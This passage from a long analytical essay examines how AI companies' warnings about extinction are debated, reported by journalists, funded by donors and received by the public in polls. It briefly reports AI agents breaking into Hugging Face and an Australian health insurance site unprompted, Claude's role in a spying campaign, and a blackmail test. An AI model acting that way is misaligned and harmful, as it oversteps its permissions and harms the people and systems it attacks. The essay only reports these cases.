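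Alexander opposes that demand in a separate essay, whose argument Mowshowitz summarises in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. "SURA" is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks humanity's best chance lies with companies that take the danger seriously and are still among the leaders. A company that stopped on principle would lose its place among them, and worried employees who resigned would no longer be working at one.

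Mowshowitz answers that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and that resigning with a public warning has obviously worked. He also thinks the two positions differ less in practice than they seem, since both men want a global pause. They disagree largely about whether a careful company at the front makes the others more careful or just speeds up the race.

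Alexander's argument is very convenient for Anthropic because it makes staying in business a duty. That doesn't refute the argument, but a company that relies on it should be able to say in advance what would lead it to stop work. Otherwise the company could use the argument to justify continuing however dangerous the work becomes, as long as somebody else is less careful.

A company can therefore be sincere without making unilateral sacrifices, but its support for unspecified rules that would bind everyone is weak evidence of sincerity because such support is easy to offer. Concrete bills are a better test because a company has to accept or resist particular duties. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and the weak enforcement powers in Anthropic's draft bill are better evidence of what each company would accept than their general statements are. The same test applies to people who deny the danger,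 and they can fail it just as easily. David Sacks and LeCun, for example, favoured light rules that suited companies they had invested in or worked for.

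## How newsrooms cover AI danger

Most people hear about an AI company's warning from a news story rather than by reading a system card or prospectus, so they depend on journalists to ask who benefits from the warning and what outsiders can check. Journalists do this inconsistently, partly because of how the warnings reach them.

### From company report to headline

Companies often send reporters an important document early under an embargo, which means the reporters agree not to publish anything until a set time. This gives them time to read a long technical report and call outside experts. But the company chooses who gets early access, and the first stories all appear at once, before most independent researchers have seen the evidence. An exclusive interview carries a greater risk, because the outlet gets a story its rivals lack and the executive gets a full hearing before anyone can object.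 Dario Amodei made his forecast about entry-level office jobs public in an interview with Axios.

Other outlets then rewrite the story and drop its conditions. OpenAI's "not sure" about GPT-2 became "too dangerous to release", Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about most tasks became one about all white-collar work, and some headlines about the blackmail test did not mention that the office was fictional. A columnist at the Swedish business site Dagens PS admitted in September 2026 that "AI can kill us all" gets more clicks than an article calling AI a good tool with limitations. He said utopian stories also do well and only nuanced ones do badly. He said he had the figures but did not print them.

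That month, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, extinction became front-page news. Mark O'Connell, a columnist for *The Irish Times*, quoted two of the headlines. The *New York Times* ran "AI could possibly end humanity. How are humans supposed to process that?" and the *Financial Times* ran "Why the AI race has its creators fearing human extinction". The second is more careful, because a reporter can establish what AI's creators fear. In the first, the newspaper itself states the possibility, then immediately asks how readers should feel about it.

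The technology journalist Karl Bode thought all of this coverage was false. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the press of telling people that software had "gained human-level awareness and was poised to kill" everyone. Neither of the headlines O'Connell quoted goes that far. Ten days earlier, in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) had argued that the panic hid a deadlier problem, the collapse of American regulators' ability to function. On the same day, *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine critical of the industry, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

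Jeff Jarvis, a journalist and media critic, complains that major outlets repeat executives' talk of doom with little checking, according to a summary by the Japanese writer yomoyomo (2026) in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*. He fears that this coverage distracts from AI's real harms and leads to rules that keep out competitors. Some reporters did check. For an Associated Press report that September, Garance Burke asked former government evaluators about the companies' safety promises. She had earlier told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that the agency's style guide warns reporters to be wary of how developers describe their own tools.

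### Eighteen pitfalls

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), is the best-known guide to these mistakes and predates ChatGPT. It draws on more than 50 stories from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Kapoor and Narayanan were thinking of stories that oversold AI's benefits, but several items apply equally well to stories about its dangers. Item 17, for example, is citing a performance figure without giving the conditions behind it. News stories made this mistake when they repeated Anthropic's claim that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign but didn't explain what the company had counted.

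Item 11 is treating company spokespeople as neutral, and item 12 is reusing their publicity language. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), an exclusive based on what executives told the outlet, comes close to both. Under the heading "Why it matters", it reports that OpenAI sees its deals with local news companies as "mission-driven endeavors, not commercial imperatives". Axios attributes this view to Tom Rubin, an OpenAI executive, but attribution is a weak safeguard when the main point is the executive's description of his own motives. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want good relations with the press, since several publishers were suing it. Axios had an interest too, because OpenAI had agreed in January 2025 to fund four of its local newsrooms.

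The first item on the list is now out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan advised journalists not to describe AI systems as acting independently of human supervision, or imply that they soon might. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. A reporter who strictly followed the advice could not have described what happened.

Timnit Gebru's version of the advice, which yomoyomo quotes, is more useful. She says that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built such a weak bridge and whether it had its permits and inspections, not why the bridge decided to fall. A reporter can write that the agents broke in and also that OpenAI built them, ran the test and failed to contain it. The same article also describes a case in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health insurance website and notice of the intrusion came 84 days later. People were responsible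 for that delay, whether they chose it or made a mistake, however independently the software had behaved.

### What researchers found when they counted

Journalists relied on company sources before the current warnings about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives (Oxford Internet Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, 2018). Industry supplied about a third of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff. Academics supplied about 17 percent, according to a Reuters Institute follow-up (2019). Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles. Brennen pointed out that news organisations had been cutting specialist reporters, who are best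 able to question a company's account.

Most of those stories promoted AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked only at reported harm. They collected online articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to help find 12,385 that described negative effects of AI, and sorted the effects into seven categories. Social, economic and environmental harms came up in 44.6 percent of the South African articles, 37.3 percent of the American ones and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse came up least in the American articles, at 31.1 percent, and most in the Australian ones, at 38.6 percent.

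The researchers also compared 7,893 American articles by the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each kind of risk.

| Kind of risk | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
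| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets covered discrimination more often than left-wing ones because they were concerned with a different kind. They complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founders as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and about the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. When covering safety failures, right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets concentrated on unreliable systems and weak safeguards. However, the right-wing group contained only about 460 articles, and paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading more than four fifths of the articles they found.

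North American newspapers cover AI more cautiously than newspapers in some other regions, but their coverage of most things is more negative. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), a McGill University study, analysed 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and 4,000 were about other subjects, for comparison. The researchers used two language models to state the moral of each article in a sentence and reduce it to two or three keywords. They classed an AI article as cautionary if any keyword fitted a list of themes such as risk, regulation and harm.

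Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions. When the researchers adjusted for whether each article's tone was negative, neutral or positive, the gap fell to 5.0 points. Tone therefore statistically accounts for about two thirds of the difference. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because describing a danger often makes an article negative.

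The comparison articles are better evidence that North American news is negative in general. The researchers estimated that 33.1 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of those about other subjects. This makes it hard to argue that North American journalists had singled out AI for alarm, at least up to September 2024. The share of AI articles that were negative was lower in the other regions, between 12.8 and 14.7 percent, but this doesn't show that North American coverage was too negative. The Chinese state controls much of that country's press, so the other regions are not a neutral standard. The study also ends two years before the extinction headlines that angered Bode.

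### Donors who fear AI

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, trains journalists for three months and then pays them to work in a newsroom for nine. It offers most fellows between $75,000 and $120,000, according to its *Fellowship* page. Hosts have included *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge and NBC News. Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky ran before he joined Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, gave Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

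In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped to pay the reporter. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about the funding, and that NBC had then quietly added a disclosure. The complaint was fair, because readers should have known about the funding from the start, but it gave them no reason to think the story was wrong. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, answered that the centre never directs coverage, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

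Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objected that Tarbell exercises influence by choosing the fellows, whatever happens afterwards. Tarbell says it chooses them for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But it is open about wanting some influence. In its appeal for donations on Manifund, it lists "shaping the broader media conversation on AI" among its achievements and says it aims to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

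The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. This is weak evidence of bias, because the Examiner's examples include deepfakes, cheating, eating disorders and the energy use of data centres, which any AI reporter might cover and which critics of extinction talk want covered more. Comparing the fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same desk would be a better test. Tani noted that some fellows had written positively about AI, or critically about Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The criticism of Anthropic is relevant because Coefficient Giving has ties to the company, which could benefit from hostile coverage of OpenAI, its main rival. Tani still advised editors to think twice about reporters whose salaries come from a group with a point of view.

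Tarbell has since pledged $10 million to newsrooms and reporting projects by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). It had previously committed only about $400,000 in grants over four years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The first grants were $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Crosson said that one firewall separates donors from the centre and another separates the centre from newsrooms. Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. These rules are sensible, but they can't stop an editor from wondering what would please a funder when a large grant is due for renewal.

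Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, makes the broader accusation that donors from effective altruism paid half a billion dollars for an "AI existential risk" ecosystem. *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an episode of the podcast AI Inside that Jarvis co-hosted, presents her case that safety groups spread fear through questionable surveys, messaging and influence over the media. The sum is plausible, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to make elite institutions take the risk seriously. Such spending helps explain why so many people repeat the warning, but it does not make the warning false. Coefficient Giving responds that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks.

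When Weiss-Blatt asked AI journalists why coverage had become so extreme, some gave a simpler explanation than donor influence. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that one told her people intuitively understand that AI could do much more than Facebook ever could. Journalists may not notice how donors affect them, but their answer deserves some weight.

Weiss-Blatt (2026) is less convincing on false balance, the mistake of presenting two views as equal when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* accuses a documentary of this for setting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt calls "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, but he has also worked on AI risk for more than two decades. At least half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys put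 the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 percent or more, so a film that includes both views is hardly comparable to one that gives equal time to a flat-earther.

Safety groups also pay for attention more directly. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and a SciShow episode it sponsored got 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says the public has a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get their information from creators. That is a reasonable argument for buying advertising, but viewers still need to know when a warning is paid for, just as they do when a creator recommends a chatbot.

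### Money from AI companies

The AI industry funds newsrooms too, on a similar scale. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft together promised $5 million in cash and $5 million in software credits to a programme for American city newspapers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). In July 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Nieman Lab (2025) reported that by January 2025 OpenAI had ties with 19 publishers and news organisations, including the Associated Press, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*. Under some of these deals, OpenAI pays to use a publisher's articles. AI companies also buy advertising from news outlets.

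The Pulitzer Center (2026), which funds journalism, describes the efforts of Google, OpenAI and others in Latin America and elsewhere as a "full charm and funding offensive". It thinks the companies want newsrooms to adopt AI and open their archives for training models. OpenAI says its partnerships show how the technology can benefit society. The Pulitzer Center discloses that it belongs to a group exploring alternatives to the companies' services.

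The two kinds of funding create different risks. Tarbell pays for reporting about AI, so it can affect which stories get written. The companies mostly pay newsrooms to use AI, which has little direct effect on any story but gives publishers a reason not to offend the companies. Engadget noted when the newspaper programme began that the *New York Times*, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting had all sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Lawsuits create the opposite incentive, because stories that damage the companies might suit the publishers suing them.

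If NBC should have disclosed its fellow's funding, other outlets should follow the same rule. *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, which published the figures on ControlAI's paid videos, was one of the first five grant recipients in the OpenAI and Microsoft programme. Nothing suggests that the grant affected the article. *The Seattle Times* was another recipient and is also one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms.

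### The sceptics' record

Critical journalism has recurring faults too. Watson's *Tech Criticism and Its Discontents* lists questions to ask of technology's critics, including whether a piece addresses a real concern or is just an easy takedown of a trendy topic. The Dagens PS columnist fails that test when he says that Coxon's post spread like a rocket with sponsors' stickers on it. He names no sponsor, and Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving. O'Connell does better on disclosure, telling readers that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars for training its models on his books. But he writes that he doesn't believe in the apocalypse "any more than I did 10 years ago", mainly because the idea helps companies raise money, which has no bearing on whether it is true.

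Several sceptical claims about AI's abilities are now old enough to check. In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in a *Nautilus* essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that making deep learning systems bigger would not make them trustworthy. Deep learning did not hit a wall. Four years later, Claude Mythos, a descendant of the same technology, found a flaw in OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. But Marcus was right that the systems would remain unreliable. In September 2026 the Dagens PS columnist, who uses Claude to sort a thousand articles in a morning, reported that an AI system had given him an expansion plan for a chain of shops that never existed.

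On 30 September 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan objected that a *New York Times* article gave no evidence for its prediction that chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". They did not say the prediction was false, but anyone who took their example as a guide to the future would have been badly surprised when ChatGPT appeared two months later.

Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* in August 2025, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" OpenAI's GPT-5 had just disappointed many users, and he thought, without firmly predicting it, that progress might now be steady but gradual. But eight months later, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was far better than its previous best model at turning software flaws into working attacks.

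Sceptics have done much better when investigating a particular product. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with helping to expose the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

Another case often cited is the *New York Times*'s admiring 2019 feature on Bakpax, which was supposed to read and grade schoolwork. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems with the article, including that nearly all its sources worked for the company. The case is less impressive than it looks because Bakpax closed in May 2022, four months before they published their criticism, so they were explaining a failure that had already happened.

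The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2022 that people were doing much of the work that the shopping app company Nate credited to AI. Federal prosecutors charged Nate's founder with fraud three years later.

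## What coverage of AI danger does to public beliefs

Americans were uneasy about AI long before extinction became front-page news in September 2026, and most of them worried more about jobs than about survival. Critics who call the warnings advertising or a distraction assume that warnings change what people think. Knowing what people thought beforehand helps test that assumption.

### What people fear

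Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, equally concerned and excited, or more excited than concerned. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 37 percent felt both equally, and 9 percent were more excited.

Job loss usually ranks at or near the top when pollsters ask about particular dangers of AI. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for Anthropic (2026). The most common fear was job loss, at 64 percent, followed by cognitive dependency, or losing the ability to think for oneself, at 56 percent. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Extinction still ranked low in October 2026, after a month of news about it, when ABC News, the *Washington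 Post* and Ipsos asked which dangers were a "high risk". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 percent chose hacking, 65 percent the loss of many jobs, and 33 percent human extinction.

Worry about jobs has also grown quickly. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

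It is much harder to say how many people fear extinction, because the answer depends on what the poll asks. The table compares six polls. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes Yahoo News and YouGov's poll of 1,770 adults. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports Politico's poll of 2,064 adults. The other three are the October poll, a YouGov survey about technology in general, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

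| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | May and June 2026 | human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
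| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

People can be somewhat concerned about a danger they consider unlikely, as most parents are about kidnapping. The difference between The Argument's 27 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fear nearly tripled over the summer.

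Headlines about these polls often overstated the answers. Politico's 63 percent combined 17 percent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* counted all of them as afraid, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further. The pollsters also put the question to people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55 and 65 percent in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

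### Experts and company staff

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. CoinGeek's *Pew Research data reveals truth about AI usage* (2025) reports that 43 percent of the public expected AI to harm them personally more than help them, compared with 15 percent of experts.

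Most young adults use chatbots, yet Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. This counts against CoinGeek's explanation that people who seldom use AI have to rely on headlines, so they imagine the worst. Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam on the subject, instead attributes the public's apprehension to fears that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can control it.

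In October 2026, Anthropic compared the public's expectations of AI with those of its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. More than half of staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August, while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees.

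The two groups disagreed much less about the present. About a quarter of each thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. Depending on the task, 19 to 40 percent of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, while at most 2 percent of employees thought so.

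If Anthropic's warnings were meant to convince ordinary Americans that AI will soon be enormously powerful, they had not worked very well by August 2026. However, the people who choose software for banks or invest pension funds' money may have been easier to convince.

### Before and after September 2026

In the first three weeks of September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Comparing polls from before and after would help show how such warnings affect public beliefs, but few pollsters asked identical questions both times. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare.

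In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 36 percent in August and 39 percent in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The margin of error was 3 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The news had reached people, since 69 percent of those in the Reuters poll said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. But both repeated questions were about society or daily life, and someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to either.

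Expectations of AI's abilities changed more. NDTV reports that when Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, 44 percent expected a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030, up from 39 percent in August. A five-point rise in samples that large is very unlikely to be chance. It is also what one would expect after a month of warnings if the warnings worked as advertising. But people also heard other AI news that month, including the release of a new Anthropic model, and the surveys cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the other news.

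### Why a trend is not enough

The same difficulty affects longer trends. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. Between those surveys, both open letters about AI appeared, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time. The share then stayed between 50 and 52 percent for three years, despite the blackmail test, the forecasts of mass unemployment and the announcement of Claude Mythos.

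A total can stay flat because large changes within it cancel out. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose by 13 points, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell by 12 points, from 59 to 47 percent. Political groups have also moved apart. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had lived through the same three years of warnings, so perhaps they read different news or trusted different people to interpret it. By then President Trump was calling the danger a hoax, which probably reassured some conservatives.

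People's existing worries can also increase their exposure to AI warnings, since editors publish more about subjects that already worry their readers, and worried people look for more news about AI. Comparing people who followed the September warnings with people who ignored them would therefore reveal little about the warnings' effect. Futurism's summary of Landymore's article said Americans were "buying" what AI leaders told them about the danger, but in a Yahoo and YouGov poll 11 months earlier, more than half of Americans already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

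Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning what each person reads. If the groups are large enough, they will differ little in age, politics and previous opinions, so any sizeable difference in their answers must come from the reading.

### Fear without political action

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about extinction can make AI seem more dangerous, but did not examine whether the headlines lead people to act. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested how well different messages mobilise people. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children did best, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

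The paper, written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, gives several reasons. People avoid thinking about death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a danger that depends on rapid progress seems remote. They also find it hard to connect extinction to their own lives, whereas they can easily picture losing a job or worry about what a chatbot is telling their child. The authors want public pressure for stricter AI policy, so they had no obvious reason to understate the effect of the most frightening message. But a message test records how people respond soon after reading, not whether they later attend a meeting or change their vote.

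The Argument's poll suggests the same weakness in real politics. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues in the early summer of 2026. Among the 27 percent who thought AI would probably cause human extinction, fewer than one in ten did. Some of them may have thought no politician could prevent extinction. Voters also had little reason to choose a party over AI policy. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24 percent.

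Support for action was high after the September warnings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 30 percent wanted development of powerful AI to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. But people can support a policy in a poll without basing their vote on it, and without a newer figure to compare with The Argument's 6 percent, it is hard to say whether AI now decides many votes.

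Unlike the headline experiments, this evidence gives the distraction charge some support. A company that warns of extinction raises a danger that many people accept and few act on. If it warned as loudly about its products' effects on children, it might face far more pressure from voters. Focusing on extinction could therefore benefit the company even if readers stayed just as concerned about present harms. The charge doesn't fit Amodei well, because he has warned about jobs as prominently as anyone.

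### How people interpret a warning

People also differ in what they think AI is, which affects how they interpret warnings that it is dangerous. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for "frames", the ready-made interpretations that people use to organise what they learn. They used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI into topics, then discussed the topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023).

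The researchers found three main debates. The first is about how developers make AI, whether by writing rules or by training ever larger systems whose abilities emerge unplanned. The second is about whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind. The third is about how people should use AI, especially whether to speed up or slow down. The researchers also describe why people need frames, for example to keep up with the news or to decide who is responsible when AI causes harm. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame.

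Whether people see AI as a tool or a mind may help explain why the same warnings leave them afraid of different things. Someone who sees AI as a tool will probably take a story about a dangerous model as a story about hackers, while someone who sees it as a mind will think of the model escaping. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found a similar pattern among 2,051 adults.

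This link is only a plausible guess, because Anthis and colleagues interviewed professionals, not ordinary readers, and their data ends in 2024. They aimed to build a theory from texts and conversations, so their study can't show how much any article changed anyone's mind.

### From danger to power to purchase

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, make one of the most recent versions of the charge that warnings about AI danger are advertising. They compare fear of AI to a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for an episode in which newspapers and officials exaggerate a threat, traditionally from outsiders such as delinquent youths. They argue that AI companies instead raise the panic about their own product. Announcing that a technology could destroy civilisation, they write, "implicitly certifies its immense power, inevitability, and, therefore,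 market value".

Like earlier versions of the charge, this one needs people to infer power from danger, and then to want the product more.

Hoes and Gilardi's results support part of the first inference, since their extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm. But readers who think AI can do harm don't necessarily think it is useful. They could easily decide that AI might cause a disaster because it is unreliable, and unreliability doesn't make people want to buy software.

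The evidence on the second inference is mixed. In the survey YouGov conducted for Anthropic, the better people thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to accept its help with it. About 75 percent rated AI at least as good as humans at research. But even for the tasks where they rated AI highest, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. Many people who believed AI was powerful were evidently still unwilling to use it, and most of them also feared losing their jobs to it.

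Fear doesn't seem to stop people from using AI, either. In the Yahoo and YouGov poll, where more than half of all respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This may be because a warning about a danger that everyone shares gives each customer very little reason to stop buying. A parent who reads that a toy contains small parts can protect a child by not buying the toy, but cancelling a chatbot subscription will not save anyone from a rogue superintelligence.

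### Warning labels and admitted weaknesses

The best-known evidence that a warning can attract people comes from television. "Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit", published in 1996 by the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack, reports experiments on whether labels warning of violent content put viewers off, as tainted fruit would, or tempt them, as forbidden fruit would. People were more interested in violent programmes that carried a warning. The usual explanation is reactance, the urge to do something because someone seems to be restricting one's freedom to do it.

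Bushman and Stack's result applies poorly to most decisions about AI. People watch violent films partly for the violence, so the label also helps them find the right film. A manager who buys software to process invoices does not want it to be dangerous. A viewer also loses an evening at most, while a company that buys the wrong software may have to use it for years, and usually several people have to approve the purchase. Buyers can also test the software on their own invoices, and they will learn more about its abilities that way than from any warning.

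Anthropic's refusal to release Claude Mythos in April 2026 is a closer match, because the company barred most people from having it. Reactance could have made some security teams more eager to get access. But they also had a good reason to want a model that found flaws in their software before attackers did, so one could not tell from their interest alone which motive they had.

Research on admitting weaknesses is somewhat closer to business. Psychologists call a message that includes points against its own side "two-sided". During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. The two-sided talk worked better on soldiers who initially disagreed, while the one-sided talk worked better on those who already agreed.

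Later experiments showed that the effect of admitting a weakness depends on whether the speaker answers it. In a 1999 review, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that left the objection unanswered were generally less persuasive. In advertisements, however, admitting a weakness without answering it made the advertiser more believable but did not reliably make the ad more persuasive.

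By this standard, a bare warning of extinction is a poor sales message. A warning followed by a description of the company's safety work is more persuasive in form, and Anthropic's espionage report followed a similar pattern, moving from Claude's part in the attack to Claude's value in defence. But advertisers usually admit only minor weaknesses, such as a limited choice of colours, so the same standard may not apply to a warning that the product could kill people. The autumn's warnings also did not leave AI executives with much credibility. Quinnipiac found in September that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, though without an earlier figure nobody can tell whether the warnings raised or lowered that trust.

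The charge that AI danger warnings work as advertising is more plausible for investors than for customers. Investors can't try out a model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to judge a company's future partly by what its leaders tell them. A warning that AI may soon outgrow human control implies that very valuable products are coming, but also that governments may ban them. The evidence from television labels and wartime radio talks doesn't show which implication would matter more to investors.

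An experiment could test whether warnings of catastrophe affect people's willingness to invest in an AI company or buy its software. Researchers could give fund managers the same financial figures for an AI company, add a warning of catastrophe from its chief executive to half of the copies, and ask everyone what they would pay for a share. They could run a similar test on software buyers with a trial subscription. Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about harm, and the autumn polls measured opinions, so neither tested what people would buy.
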